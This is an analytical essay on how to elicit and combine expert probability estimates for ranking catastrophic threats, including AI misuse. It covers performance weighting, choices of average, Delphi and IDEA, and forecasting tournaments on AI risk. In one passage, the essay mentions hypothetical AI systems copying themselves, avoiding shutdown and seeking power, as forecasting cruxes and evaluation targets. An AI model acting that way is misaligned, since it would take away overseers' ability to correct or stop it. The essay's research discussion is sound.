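In his reply to Clemen, Cooke split the questions of 13 larger studies in half and used each half to predict the other. Performance weighting beat equal weighting in 20 of the 26 comparisons, which he says would happen about one time in 800 if the methods were equally good. That figure treats the two halves of each study as independent, although the same experts answered both. Performance weighting won both halves in nine studies, lost both in two and split the other two. If the methods were equally good, it would win at least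 nine of the 11 studies with a clear winner about 3% of the time. The evidence still favours performance weighting, but less strongly than Cooke suggests.

Shi-Woei Lin and Chih-Hsing Cheng repeated the leave-one-out test on more studies. In 2008, they found a significant advantage for performance weighting across 28 studies, but a year later, with 40 studies, they found no significant difference. In *The reliability of aggregated probability judgments obtained through Cooke's classical model* (2009), they concluded that earlier work might have slightly overrated the method and questioned whether calibration questions were worth the cost.

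Cooke's side made the same objection to the leave-one-out design and also questioned the calculations. In *Progress with Out of Sample Validation*, Cooke and Colson (2015) compared Lin and Cheng's 2008 figures with the originals. For a panel on space debris, the performance-weighted score was 0.25 in the original analysis and 0.000006 in Lin and Cheng's. Discrepancies that large are a good reason to put little weight on Lin and Cheng's results as evidence for or against performance weighting.

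Lin and Cheng also found that both kinds of pool significantly outperformed the best single expert. But the best expert can beat the equally weighted pool on the questions used to choose that expert. In the 33 studies that Colson and Cooke reviewed, the best expert typically scored 1.84 times as high as that pool. Part of a top score is luck, which doesn't carry over to new questions. Still, relying on a single expert is not always a mistake. Cooke and colleagues found that performance weighting did best on held-back questions in studies where it gave all the weight to one person. Its typical advantage over equal weighting was 2.0 in those studies and 1.4 in the others.

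In 2013, Cooke recommended that these tests use fewer than half the questions to set the weights and keep at least eight for the test, but his 2017 study with Colson used 80% to set the weights. Performance weighting did better than equal weighting in most studies with either split, so the choice of split does not seem to explain its success.

Performance weighting can still fail in an individual study. In the San Diego study, which had eight experts, it scored 0.61 on the questions used to set the weights, and equal weighting scored 0.36. But on held-back questions, it did worse than equal weighting no matter how many questions Colson and Cooke used to set the weights.

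Fergus Bolger and Gene Rowe made a broader objection in *Risk Analysis*, arguing that unequal weights were unlikely to bring significant benefits because expertise is so hard to measure reliably and validly. Cooke replied in *The Aggregation of Expert Judgment* (2015) that they had not used the extensive public data on experts' performance. Bolger and Rowe (2015) answered in *There is Data, and then there is Data* that only experiments could settle the question. Cooke's data come from commissioned studies that did not deliberately vary factors such as how closely the calibration questions resembled the target questions, which may be the most important factor for AI catastrophes.

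The two sides also disagree about what scoring should reward. Clemen asked whether the classical model encourages honest answers to each individual question, as the Brier score does. Cooke replied with two imaginary weather forecasters who give the same spread of probabilities over 1,000 days. The first is perfectly calibrated. When the second says 45% or less, it never rains, and when she says 55% or more, it always does. Her Brier score is better, 0.08 against 0.17, but Cooke considers her wildly inaccurate because her probabilities do not match how often it rains. The second forecaster would still be the more useful adviser to a ministry ranking threats.

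### The same experts under both methods

Hemming and colleagues applied both kinds of weighting to the same forecasts. The forecasts came from 58 volunteers in eight groups, who answered 13 questions about future events on the Great Barrier Reef, such as how much coral bleaching the next survey would find at a particular reef. Later monitoring provided the correct answers. The table shows the median results for the eight groups.

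| Method | Calibration score | Information score | Combined score | 90% ranges containing the truth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal weights, averaging quantiles | 0.10 | 1.51 | 0.14 | 77% |
| Equal weights, pooling distributions | 0.36 | 1.14 | 0.41 | 85% |
| Performance weights with a cut-off | 0.36 | 1.56 to 1.68 | 0.50 to 0.60 | 85% |

Performance weighting made the ranges narrower without making them less reliable. But Hemming and colleagues scored the methods on the same questions they had used to set the weights, so the comparison is biased in its favour. The best estimates from performance weighting were also less reliable. In some groups, they were further from the truth than the middle-ranked member's estimates.

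Changing how the analysts handled zeros affected calibration more than the weights did. Two questions had true values of zero, which the classical model counted as outside many experts' ranges. When the analysts replaced those zeros with a tiny positive number, the median calibration score rose from 0.36 to above 0.53 for most methods. Questions about rare AI incidents would often have true values of zero too.

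The team also struggled to find questions that new data would answer within three to six months, even though scientists monitor the reef closely. They concluded that performance weights can help, but that nobody can guarantee in advance that they will.

### Where the two sides agree

Both sides would rather use a group than pick one expert by reputation. In the Melbourne study, some individuals did better than their group's average, but experience, colleagues' recommendations and self-ratings did not predict which ones. In *The Value of Performance Weights and Discussion in Aggregated Expert Judgements*, Hanea, McBride and colleagues describe the value of structured groups as generally agreed, though people still dispute how best to question them and combine their answers.

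Researchers on both sides also agree that performance weights do better on the questions used to set them than on new ones, and that their main benefit is narrower ranges. The evidence on single best estimates is less consistent. In his 2008 reply, Cooke cited an earlier test that found no significant difference in accuracy between the medians from equal and performance weighting, but his later, larger comparisons found a modest advantage for performance weighting.

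Calibration questions can be useful even if the organisers end up weighting everyone equally. Hemming and colleagues value them mainly as evidence about which combination best represents the panel's uncertainty, which may be the equally weighted one. The remaining disagreement is largely about whether the improvement is worth the time and money.

### When the average matters more than the weights

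Organisers who agree to weight experts equally can still get opposite rankings of rare threats. Suppose five experts estimate the chance that each of two attacks will happen within five years.

| | Threat X | Threat Y | Ranked first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts' answers | 0.1%, 0.1%, 0.2%, 0.2%, 20% | 1%, 1%, 2%, 2%, 3% | |
| Arithmetic mean | 4.1% | 1.8% | X |
| Median | 0.2% | 2% | Y |
| Geometric mean | 0.4% | 1.6% | Y |

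Armstrong recommends a trimmed mean for combining forecasts from five or more methods. Without the highest and lowest answers, the mean here is 0.17% for X and 1.7% for Y, so Y again ranks first.

Changing the weights has less effect unless the change is large. Suppose the expert who gave X 20% also gave Y 3%. If the analyst uses the arithmetic mean and halves that expert's weight from 20% to 10%, X still comes first. The weight has to fall to about 7% before Y overtakes X. Performance weighting can easily cut an expert's weight that far, but only if the organisers have calibration questions that help measure how well experts judge rare attacks.

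The right average depends on why one expert said 20%. She may have meant to type 0.2%, thought the question included failed attempts, or not thought carefully about the difference between 1 in 5 and 1 in 500. In those cases, the median protects the ranking from her mistake.

But she may know something the others don't, such as a recent laboratory result that removes what they see as the main obstacle. *Average probabilities, not log odds* defends the arithmetic mean for this reason. The paper argues that when one expert says 1% and another says 0.01%, the possibility that the first has already considered the grounds for a low estimate and has good reason to go higher should matter most. A geometric mean gives that possibility little weight.

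If she is right, the chance of X is 20%, and if the other four are right, it is about 0.15%. If the ministry thinks each of the five is equally likely to be right, the overall chance is 0.2 × 20% + 0.8 × 0.15%, or 4.1%, which is the arithmetic mean. X ranks above Y, whose chance is 1.8%, as long as she has more than about a 1 in 12 chance of being right.

The geometric mean suits a different situation, where all five experts have similar evidence and misjudge the order of magnitude independently. The organisers can't tell from the numbers alone which situation they are in, so they have to ask her for her reasons. If they can't ask her, they should at least publish the ranking under both averages, so that the ministry can see that the order depends on one person.

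### Averaging probabilities and averaging quantiles

When experts give whole ranges, the analyst faces a similar choice. The analyst can pool their distributions by averaging the probabilities they give to an outcome, such as "more than 60,000 deaths", or average their quantiles, which are the numbers they give for a set probability, such as 95%.

Suppose one expert thinks an attack would kill between 0 and 10,000 people and another thinks it would kill between 0 and 100,000, with every number in each range equally likely. Averaging their quantiles and averaging their probabilities both give a mean of 27,500 deaths. But averaging the quantiles produces a range of 0 to 55,000, so the chance of more than 60,000 deaths is zero, even though the second expert put it at 40%. Averaging the probabilities gives a 20% chance.

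Some statisticians recommend averaging quantiles because pooled distributions can be too wide, especially when experts agree on how uncertain the answer is but place their ranges slightly differently. In practice, the averaged ranges have often been much too narrow. Colson and Cooke report that averaged quantiles had calibration scores below 0.05 in 18 of 33 studies, and below 0.001 in nine. In the Melbourne study, even after the correction for zeros, the averaged 90% ranges contained the truth 76% of the time, compared with 90% for most of the pooled ranges. Pooling distributions is the safer choice for threats that matter mainly because of their worst outcomes.

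### Pushing pooled forecasts towards 0 or 1

After averaging the experts' probabilities, some forecasters "extremize" the result by moving it further from 50%. They reason that each expert is cautious because of having only part of the evidence, while the group has enough to be more confident.

If five experts start from 50% and each moves to 70% because of a separate piece of evidence, someone who had all five pieces should be about 99% confident. If all five saw the same evidence, the combined estimate should stay at 70%. *Modeling Probability Forecasts via Information Diversity* (2014) shows that the best amount of extremizing, or pushing the combined estimate toward 0% or 100%, depends on how much the forecasters' information overlaps.

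A common formula replaces the pooled probability p with:

pᵃ / [pᵃ + (1 − p)ᵃ]

With a = 2, 70% rises modestly to 84%, but 1% falls roughly a hundredfold, to about 0.01%. Analysts can choose the value of a from past results if they have hundreds of resolved forecasts about ordinary events, but they have no comparable record for catastrophes.

Extremizing every threat's probability with the same value of a preserves the threats' order by probability but can change their order by expected loss. In the earlier example, the arithmetic means of 4.1% for X and 1.8% for Y would become 0.18% and 0.03%. If Y would do three times as much damage as X, Y has the higher expected loss before the adjustment and X has the higher expected loss afterwards.

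For rare events, the adjustment can move the estimate in the wrong direction. Suppose a certain kind of attack normally has a 0.1% chance of happening, and two experts each raise their estimate to 1% because of separate warning signs. Someone who knew about both signs should put the chance at about 9%. The formula instead lowers the experts' 1% to 0.01%, because it treats 1% as a cautious "no."

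## Letting experts see and discuss each other's estimates

To find out why one expert said 20% when the other four said 0.2% or less, organisers can let the panel compare estimates and explain their reasons. But once experts have heard each other's answers, their errors are no longer independent.

### What a panel gains and loses by talking

Discussion helps mainly by letting experts share what they know. A virologist may know that most people who try a certain step in making a pathogen fail, while a security researcher knows that a new AI model gives good advice on that step. Neither can estimate the threat well alone. Discussion can also show that an expert misread the question, because when she has to justify an estimate of 20%, she will usually reveal what she thought she was estimating.

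Discussion does not catch every misreading of a question. In *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation*, Murray, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) had to exclude two experts' answers from a workshop on AI and malware because later conversations showed that the experts had misunderstood the question.

Experts who see each other's estimates may change their own for bad reasons. *A normative theory of luck* distinguishes people who defer because they think others know more from people who conform because they feel uncomfortable disagreeing with the group. A junior analyst might do both after a former intelligence chief has spoken. The first number anyone mentions can also anchor later estimates, even if the speaker was guessing. *The Power of Social Influence on Estimation Accuracy* (Gürçay, Mellers and Baron, 2014) lists other known failings, including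 members making less effort in a group and groups dwelling on what everyone already knows, which removes much of the reason for meeting.

Losing independence can make the experts' average much less accurate. Suppose the errors of ten experts have a correlation of 0.3 before they talk and 0.6 afterwards. If each expert's error variance stays at σ², the variance of their average rises from 0.37σ² to 0.64σ². Discussion would have to cut each expert's error variance by 42% to offset this increase.

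### Committees, Delphi and IDEA

In an ordinary committee, the chair reads out the question, somebody suggests a number, and the experts argue until they settle on one. Nobody records what each person thought beforehand. The experts can share evidence, but nothing stops the first or most senior speaker from setting the answer.

The Delphi method replaces the meeting with written rounds:

1. A facilitator sends every expert the same question and evidence.
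2. Each expert answers privately and gives reasons.
3. The facilitator circulates a summary of the answers, and usually the reasons, without names.
4. Each expert privately keeps or changes their estimate.
5. After a few rounds, an analyst takes the mean or median of the final answers.

The IDEA protocol keeps the private estimates but has the experts talk to each other. They first study and answer the question alone, then see everyone's answers, usually under code names. A facilitator leads one discussion and asks the people with the highest and lowest estimates to explain them. The experts don't have to agree. Murray and colleagues explain that the discussion is meant to clear up ambiguous wording, share evidence and encourage critical thinking. Each expert then makes a second private estimate, and the analyst averages these.

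| Feature | What it guards against | Committee | Delphi | IDEA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Private first estimate | Anchoring on the first number spoken | No | Yes | Yes |
| Estimates shown without names | Deference to senior people | No | Yes | Usually |
| Exchange of reasons | Missing evidence and misread questions | Yes | In writing, if the organisers ask | Yes |
| Private final estimate | Pressure to conform in public | No | Yes | Yes |
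| Calculated average | One person dictating the result | No | Yes | Yes |

These protections have drawbacks. Anonymity stops experts from deferring to a famous name, but it also hides that the 20% estimate came from the only panel member who has worked on the problem. *The Delphi method*, part of OTexts' online forecasting textbook, points out that the experts in a Delphi exercise never meet, so the facilitator has to pass on anything important. A careless summary could leave out the most important argument. The live discussion in IDEA reduces that risk but lets confident talkers sway the group again. Because the second estimate is private, experts don't have to disagree aloud, but the loudest person in the room may already have won them over.

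Gürçay and colleagues describe Delphi as repeating until the group reaches consensus, which gives an outlier a reason to give in, if only to end the exercise. A fixed number of rounds avoids this problem, and few may be needed. In one set of online guessing games in *Modelling Influence and Opinion Evolution in Online Collective Behaviour*, the median error fell from 11.9 to 10.0 after players first saw others' answers, but only to 9.8 after another round.

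IDEA's four-step question addresses a different kind of anchoring, in which experts stick to their own first thought. People who start with a best estimate tend to draw a narrow range around it, so IDEA asks for both ends of the range first. It asks last for the expert's confidence in the range, which lets the analyst convert everyone's ranges to the same confidence level. Suppose an expert expects between 20 and 80 ransomware attacks on hospitals next quarter, with a best estimate of 40 and 60% confidence. To get a 90% range, the analyst multiplies the distance from the best estimate to each end by 90/60, which gives 10 to 100. This is only a rule of thumb, and it can produce impossible values, such as a negative number of attacks, which the analyst has to replace with zero.

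### Delphi against averages and committees

*The Delphi Technique as a Forecasting Tool* (Rowe and Wright, 1999) reviewed experiments that compared Delphi with other ways of using a group. Delphi did better than a plain average of independent estimates in 12 studies, worse in two and equally well in two. Compared with groups that met and talked freely, it did better in five studies, worse in one and equally well in two.

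The evidence that Delphi beats a plain average is fairly strong, but the evidence that it beats a committee is thin. If Delphi made no difference, the chance of it winning at least 12 of 14 decided comparisons with a plain average would be less than 1%, while the chance of it winning at least five of six with a committee would be about 11%. Win counts also leave out how large each win was. Rowe and Wright found no consistent evidence that Delphi was better than other structured procedures, and they warn that the typical laboratory version differs in important ways from the original idea.

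In an introduction to that review, Armstrong (1999) noted that there were few validation studies and that they often left out the relevant conditions. It is therefore hard to know which of Delphi's features improve accuracy, so an organiser who drops the written reasons to save time can't tell how much accuracy is lost.

### When opinions converge but accuracy does not improve

*How social influence can undermine the wisdom of crowd effect* (Lorenz, Rauhut and colleagues, 2011) tested what happens when people share their estimates without giving reasons. In groups of 12, 144 students in Zurich answered six factual questions, such as how many murders Switzerland recorded in 2006. They answered each question five times and earned money for accuracy. Between rounds, they saw their group's average on two questions, every group member's answers on two others, and nothing on the remaining two.

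When students saw other people's answers, their own answers became much more similar, but the error of the group's combined estimate barely changed. They also became more confident than students who didn't see others' answers. The true value ended up closer to the edge of the group's answers, so an official who looked at the range would have been more likely to miss it.

A simple identity shows how the members of a group can become more accurate while the group does not:

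average squared error of the members = squared error of the group's average + variance of the answers

Suppose five experts estimate the number of ransomware attacks at 20, 30, 40, 50 and 60, and the true number turns out to be 60. The experts' average squared error is 600, the squared error of their average estimate, 40, is 400, and the variance of their estimates is 200. After talking, they change their estimates to 38, 39, 40, 41 and 42. Their average squared error falls by about a third, to 402, but their average estimate is still 40, and the range of estimates no longer includes the true number.

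The identity helps explain an apparent contradiction. In response to the Zurich result, Gürçay and colleagues let groups of eight to ten students discuss each of 16 factual questions online for 90 seconds. After the discussion, individual estimates were significantly more accurate on 12 of the 16 questions. Students who worked alone and answered twice did not improve on any. But *Network Structures of Collective Intelligence* (Becker, Almaatouq and Horvát, 2020) reanalysed the data and found that the group's average had moved closer to the truth in only 55% of cases, which might be chance. A ministry that plans to average its experts' answers anyway needs discussion to improve the average, not just the individual estimates.

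The Zurich experiment also shows that the choice of feedback can shift a panel's estimates. The average the students saw was the arithmetic mean, which a few enormous guesses had inflated. For Switzerland's population density, the first answers had a mean of 2,644 people per square kilometre and a median of 130, while the true figure was 184. Because most students had guessed too low, the inflated means happened to pull some groups towards the truth. A facilitator of a panel judging rare threats would do better to circulate the median and the full list of estimates.

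### Who moves the group

Sharing estimates is more likely to help when no one person has too much influence. Becker, Brackbill and Centola (2017), in *The Network Dynamics of Social Influence in the Wisdom of Crowds*, randomly assigned people to one of two networks or a control condition. In one network, everyone had the same number of contacts. In the other, everyone saw the answers of one central person. Sharing estimates made the group's average more accurate in the equal network and less accurate in the centralised one.

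The equal networks improved because people who were initially more accurate also changed their answers less, so the rest of the group's answers moved towards theirs. *Improving Collective Estimations Using Resistance to Social Influence* uses this resistance to change to improve the combined estimate. The approach fails if the most resistant people are inaccurate. In the 2020 experiment by Becker and colleagues, groups became less accurate when the members who changed their answers least had the largest errors.

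That experiment compared discussion with an exchange of numbers. The researchers placed 4,000 people in online groups of 20 and gave each group one of ten questions. Half the groups chatted for three minutes. The other half saw each other's estimates over several rounds but could not talk, much like a Delphi exercise in which no one explains their estimates. The group's average estimate improved in 54% of the discussions and 45% of the numerical exchanges, and neither figure was clearly different from chance.

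Whether discussion helped depended on the first estimates. Discussion improved the group's average 69% of the time when most members started on the same side of that average as the truth, but only 40% of the time when most started on the other side. The starting positions made little difference when people exchanged only numbers. *Effects of Social Influence on the Wisdom of Crowds* (2012) had similarly argued, from a mathematical model, that social influence can't be judged good or bad without knowing how diverse and accurate the group was at the start.

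Becker and colleagues attribute the pattern to members who dominate the discussion and pull the average towards their own first estimates. If influence is unrelated to accuracy, the chance that a dominant member pulls the average the right way equals the share of members who started on the right side. Their data fit this account. Groups were more likely to improve when the most talkative member had started on the right side, and talkative people were hardly more accurate than quiet ones.

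This is worrying for a panel on rare threats, because discussion is most likely to do harm when a lone dissenter is right. Suppose four experts say 0.2% or less and one says 20%, so the mean is about 4%. If the true chance is close to 0.1%, four of the five started on the same side of the mean as the truth, and discussion will probably improve the mean. If the true chance is close to 20%, only the dissenter did, and discussion will probably make the mean worse unless her reasons persuade the others. The experiments used factual questions and anonymous strangers, and Becker and colleagues suspect that status and group norms have stronger effects in real organisations.

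Concentrated influence sometimes helps a group. *The distribution of initial estimates moderates the effect of social influence* (Almaatouq, Rahimian and colleagues, 2022) reanalysed four experiments with 2,885 people and found that when a few first estimates were extremely high, groups did better if some members had more influence than others. Extreme estimates distort a plain mean, and a person who happens to be influential is unlikely to be one of the few who gave them. An organiser can get much of the same protection by taking the median, without anyone dominating the discussion.

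### Discussing reasons in small groups

The most favourable results for discussion come from small groups that work separately. In *Aggregated knowledge from a small number of debates outperforms the wisdom of large crowds*, Navajas, Niella and colleagues (2017) asked 5,180 people at a live event to estimate quantities such as the height of the Eiffel Tower. Participants first answered alone, then formed groups of five that had one minute per question to agree on an answer. The average of four groups' answers had an error 49% smaller than the average of 1,400 individual first answers.

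A second chance to think does not explain the improvement. On questions that the groups had not discussed, averaging people's second answers instead of their first reduced the error by less than 3%.

However, a single group's agreed answer was no better than the average of five people's first answers. The advantage appeared only when the researchers averaged the answers of three or more groups. Discussion brought the answers within each group closer together but pushed the groups' answers further apart, so errors could still cancel when the groups were averaged. A ministry with twenty experts might therefore do better with four panels of five, kept apart until the end, than with one panel of twenty.

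Barrera-Lemarchand, Lescano-Charreau and colleagues (2025), in *Collective problem decomposition drives the wisdom of deliberative crowds*, repeated the experiment in online chatrooms to study what successful groups talk about. They put 500 people in groups of four, with up to five minutes per question. This time, single groups beat the average of their members' first answers by about 39%. Groups that broke the question into parts and estimated each part had smaller errors than groups that combined their initial estimates.

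To test whether the method caused the difference, the researchers told 30 groups to break the problem down and another 30 to share and combine their initial estimates. The groups that broke the problem down had modestly smaller errors. In a third experiment, people who did this together improved more than people who did it alone. For a panel on AI misuse, this suggests that a facilitator should ask what an attacker would have to do, and how likely each step is to succeed, before asking anyone to defend an overall estimate.

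Experts can work out the height of a tower more easily than next year's number of cyberattacks, so tests on future events are more relevant. *Democratic Forecast* (Deroy, 2022) reports that small groups of laypeople who talked face to face predicted the future better than individuals and crowds did. The Good Judgment Project, which competed in a US government forecasting tournament from 2011 to 2015, randomly assigned some volunteers to online teams and others to work alone. In 2014, the project's researchers reported that the teams were more accurate. Those forecasters could see their scores as events unfolded, so they could learn whose arguments deserved attention, whereas a panel on engineered pathogens has no such feedback.

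Murray and colleagues cite a 2016 study by Anca Hanea and others as showing that the discussion in IDEA makes answers more accurate. The benefit may differ for one-off catastrophes, where experts can't find out whether they were right to change their minds.

### Two attempts to settle disputes about catastrophe

The Forecasting Research Institute, a non-profit that studies forecasting methods, has twice studied whether argument brings people closer to agreement about catastrophic risk. In its 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, 89 experts and 80 superforecasters (generalists who had been highly accurate in forecasting tournaments) estimated the chances of disasters caused by AI, nuclear weapons, pathogens and other dangers. Hadshar, who wrote up the AI results with the institute, describes four stages between June and October. Participants refined their estimates and reasons in teams,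 and each team summarised its main arguments. The organisers rewarded accuracy and gave prizes for good explanations.

Nobody will be able to score a forecast about 2100 for decades, so for questions that ran beyond 2030, the organisers asked participants to predict what other experts and superforecasters would say, and rewarded those who came closest. This method, called reciprocal scoring, may favour accuracy if most participants are sensible, but someone who correctly predicts everyone else's mistakes also scores well. Superforecasters scored better than experts because they were better at predicting other superforecasters. Hadshar notes that superforecasters are a fairly small social group whose members have spent a lot of time discussing forecasts together.

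After months of discussion, the AI experts and superforecasters still disagreed about the probability that AI will cause human extinction by 2100. The experts' median estimate was 3%, and the superforecasters' was 0.38%. The tournament had 59 questions, so participants had limited time to discuss any one of them. But despite the roughly eightfold difference in their estimates, both groups gave AI the largest share when the organisers asked how to divide an extra $10,000 among efforts to prevent the various disasters.

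The second attempt, *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, focused on a single dispute: whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, defined as human extinction or a collapse from which humanity does not recover. The question covered every way AI might cause this, not only misuse. For eight weeks in 2023, 22 people who disagreed strongly about it read background material, debated online and by video, and looked for cruxes, which are questions that will be answered soon, usually by 2030, and whose answers would change people's minds about the larger question.

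| | Sceptical group | Concerned group |
|---|---|---|
| Members | 9 superforecasters, 2 domain experts | 11 domain experts |
| Median time spent | 80 hours | 31 hours |
| Existential catastrophe from AI by 2100, first estimate | 0.10% | 25% |
| Same question, final estimate | 0.12% | 20% |
| AI that outthinks people in nearly all economically relevant fields by 2100 | 90% | 88% |
| Year AI displaces humans as the main force shaping the future | 2450 | 2045 |
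| Severe harm to humanity from AI within 1,000 years | 30% | 40% |

The concerned group's median estimate fell by five percentage points, but the debate may not have caused the drop. Six members lowered their estimates, and three of them attributed the change to growing attention to AI risk from policymakers and the public after the release of GPT-4. There was no comparison group that followed the news without debating, so there is no way to separate the effect of the debate from that of the news.

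Misunderstanding does not seem to explain the remaining gap, since each group could summarise the other's arguments well. The groups largely agreed on whether powerful AI was coming, but disagreed about how soon AI would far surpass people, how often it would develop dangerous goals, how hard it would be to kill everyone, and how well society would respond. The sceptics started from the observation that the world usually changes slowly, while the concerned group started from what happened to other large animals when humans arrived and put more trust in multi-step theoretical arguments.

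Part of the disagreement was about timing. The groups' estimates were 30% and 40% when the question covered the next thousand years and counted large falls in population or well-being as well as extinction. An organiser who asks only about a short period may wrongly conclude that experts disagree about whether something will happen, when they actually disagree about how soon.

Even the best cruxes were likely to narrow the disagreement only slightly. One of the strongest was whether METR, an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities, or a similar group would find by 2030 that an AI system could do things such as copy itself and avoid being shut down. Rosenberg and colleagues calculated that learning the answer would narrow the gap between a typical pair of opponents from 22.7 percentage points to 21.5 on average.

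The arithmetic shows why such effects tend to be small. In an example from the study, a concerned participant starts at 25% and gives a certain event a 20% chance of happening. Her estimate would drop to 6.2% if the event happened and rise to 29.7% if it didn't. The average of the two, weighted by their chances, is still 25%. She would change her mind a great deal only if the event happened, which she already considers unlikely.

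The groups also wanted different evidence. The concerned group's best cruxes were mostly about research on making AI systems behave as intended, while the sceptics' were about lethal technologies and demonstrations of AI systems seeking power. Near-term economic effects, which people often argue about, were not strong cruxes for either group. Even if nobody changes their mind, a ministry can use these differences to see which tests would persuade which advisers.

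The organisers chose these participants because they disagreed, so an ordinary panel might converge more. If it did, its organisers would still need to know why.

### Recording how a panel came to agree

An organiser can measure agreement as soon as the experts submit their final estimates, but may never be able to measure accuracy if the threat is rare. The best substitute is a record of how the experts reached agreement. It should include each expert's private first estimate, their final estimate, and their reason for any change, which they write privately before seeing the final results. In this invented example, five experts estimate the chance of a pathogen attack within five years.

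| Expert | First estimate | Final estimate | Reason for the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.1% | 0.1% | None |
| B | 0.1% | 1% | Learned of a new laboratory result |
| C | 0.2% | 1% | "B knows this field better than I do" |
| D | 0.2% | 0.2% | None |
| E | 20% | 2% | Had counted failed attempts |

The mean falls from 4.1% to 0.9%, mostly because E had misread the question and corrected her answer. This is an improvement, and the organisers should discard her first answer. The median rises from 0.2% to 1%, which looks like a response to the laboratory result. But C reported no view about that result and simply deferred to B. If the analyst restores her earlier estimate of 0.2%, the median also returns to 0.2%, so the whole increase depends on C's deference. C may be right to defer to B, but the ministry should know that it is relying on B's judgment twice.

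A recording of the discussion would show who spoke most, and the analyst could check whether the final estimates had moved towards that person's first estimate. The organisers should also note which documents each expert had read and any relevant news that broke between the rounds. They should publish two rankings, one based on the first estimates and one based on the final estimates.

Calibration questions can provide a more direct test. If the experts answer some of them before and after discussion, the organisers can check whether the panel's average moved closer to the truth and whether the experts' ranges still contain the true values as often as they should. If the ranges shrink by half and start missing the true values, the experts have become more confident than their knowledge justifies.

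## Domain experts compared with forecasters who have a track record

Discussion can only draw on what the participants know, so organisers also have to decide whom to invite. For AI misuse, the choice is usually between domain experts, such as virologists and security researchers, and superforecasters. This choice can largely determine the result. In the 2022 tournament, AI experts' and superforecasters' final estimates of the chance of extinction from AI differed by a factor of about eight.

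### What each group brings

Domain experts know how an attack would work and where it would probably fail. For example, a security researcher may know that a published method works only against software that almost no hospital still runs. Skill with probabilities can't replace that knowledge. Domain experts also tend to hear about new results first.

The case for forecasters begins with the fact that credentials have been a poor guide to accuracy. Harford (2026), in *AI can forecast the future. Should we let it?*, recalls that the psychologist Philip Tetlock was struck in the 1980s by highly credentialed analysts who could not all be right, because they disagreed fundamentally about how the cold war was going and what would happen next.

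Good forecasters often start with a base rate, which is how often similar events have happened, and then adjust it. Suppose a ministry asks for the chance that criminals will shut down the national power grid next year. A specialist might picture each step of the attack and find it plausible. If the records cover 200 country-years without such an attack, a forecaster would start with a yearly chance of about 1 in 200 or lower. But if a new AI model has made the attack much easier, that base rate is out of date, and the forecaster may need the specialist to point this out.

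Superforecasters also tend to have less stake in the answer. A virologist whose laboratory depends on biodefence grants benefits if the ministry ranks pathogens first. Forecasting companies, however, profit from seeming accurate. Good Judgment's *Superforecasters Outscored Polymarket on the 2026 Senate Races* (2026) gives its superforecasters a Brier score of 0.086 on 16 US Senate races, against 0.101 for the betting market Polymarket (lower is better). They stayed ahead whichever way the undecided Alaska race went. But they had given Democrats better odds than the market did in several races that Democrats won, so a single national swing towards Democrats could explain much of the lead.

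### How the 2022 tournament turned out

By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's shorter-term questions had answers, on subjects including bioweapons, renewable energy and AI. The Forecasting Research Institute reported the scores in *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* Superforecasters and domain experts were almost equally accurate. The best and worst groups of participants differed by only 0.18 standard deviations, which could easily be chance. Educated members of the public did much worse, scoring 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant.

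Individual forecasters in both groups failed to beat two simple rules, predicting no change and extending the current trend. The rules did well partly because many questions were about unlikely events, which did not happen, or about quantities that change slowly. A ministry can't rank catastrophes by predicting no change, since every threat that has never happened would get a forecast of zero. But for a quantity such as annual fraud losses, it could ask experts to start from the trend and justify any departure from it.

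Taking the median of the participants' forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation, more than five times the gap between the groups. There was weak evidence that the medians beat the no-change rule, but they did not beat the trend. For questions like these, combining several people's forecasts seems to matter more than whether those people are domain experts or forecasters with a track record.

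The groups tied overall but differed clearly on AI. The table gives the probability each group had assigned to the results AI systems later achieved.

| AI result | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
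| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

If the four results were independent, they would be about 65 times more likely under the experts' probabilities than under the superforecasters'. But the same rapid improvement in language models produced all four, so it is safer to treat them as one large surprise, which the experts had considered two or three times as likely as the superforecasters did.

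On climate technology, superforecasters came closer than experts did. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024. The superforecasters' median forecast was $4.50 and the experts' was $3.50. Machines that capture carbon dioxide from the air removed 0.01 million tonnes that year. Superforecasters had expected 0.32 million and experts 0.60 million.

The experts expected faster change in both AI and climate technology than the superforecasters did, which made their forecasts more accurate for AI but less accurate for climate technology. Which group deserves more trust may therefore depend on how fast the technology is changing. This is harder to apply to AI misuse, because the models may improve quickly while laboratory work, criminal organisation and public defences change slowly.

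### Forecasts of a laboratory trial

Unlike the tournament's AI questions, which were about what models can do, a trial by the non-profit Active Site measured what people can do with them. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, randomly assigned 153 novices to use either the internet alone or the internet and leading AI models. For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, both groups attempted laboratory tasks of the kind needed to reconstruct a virus.

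Five of the 76 people without AI models (6.6%) completed all three core tasks, as did four of the 77 people with them (5.2%). Chance could easily explain a difference this small.

The Forecasting Research Institute asked 77 people to predict the results before anyone knew them. Parry, Williams and colleagues report the median forecasts in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift from LLMs?*

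| | People | Success without AI models | Success with AI models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 30 | 8% | 16% |
| Biosecurity experts | 30 | between the other two groups | between the other two groups |
| Virologists | 17 | 30% | 40% |
| All forecasters | 77 | 12% | 27% |
| Assumption used to plan the trial | | 18.8% | 40.4% |
| Actual result | 153 | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The statistical evidence for differences between the groups is weak. If virologists were no different from everyone else, a gap as large as the one in their forecasts of success for people with AI models would arise by chance about 6.5% of the time. The figure for the gap between superforecasters and all the experts is 24%. For forecasts of success without AI models, the two figures are 18% and 73%. When Parry and colleagues resampled their data, the three groups kept the same order in more than 75% of the samples.

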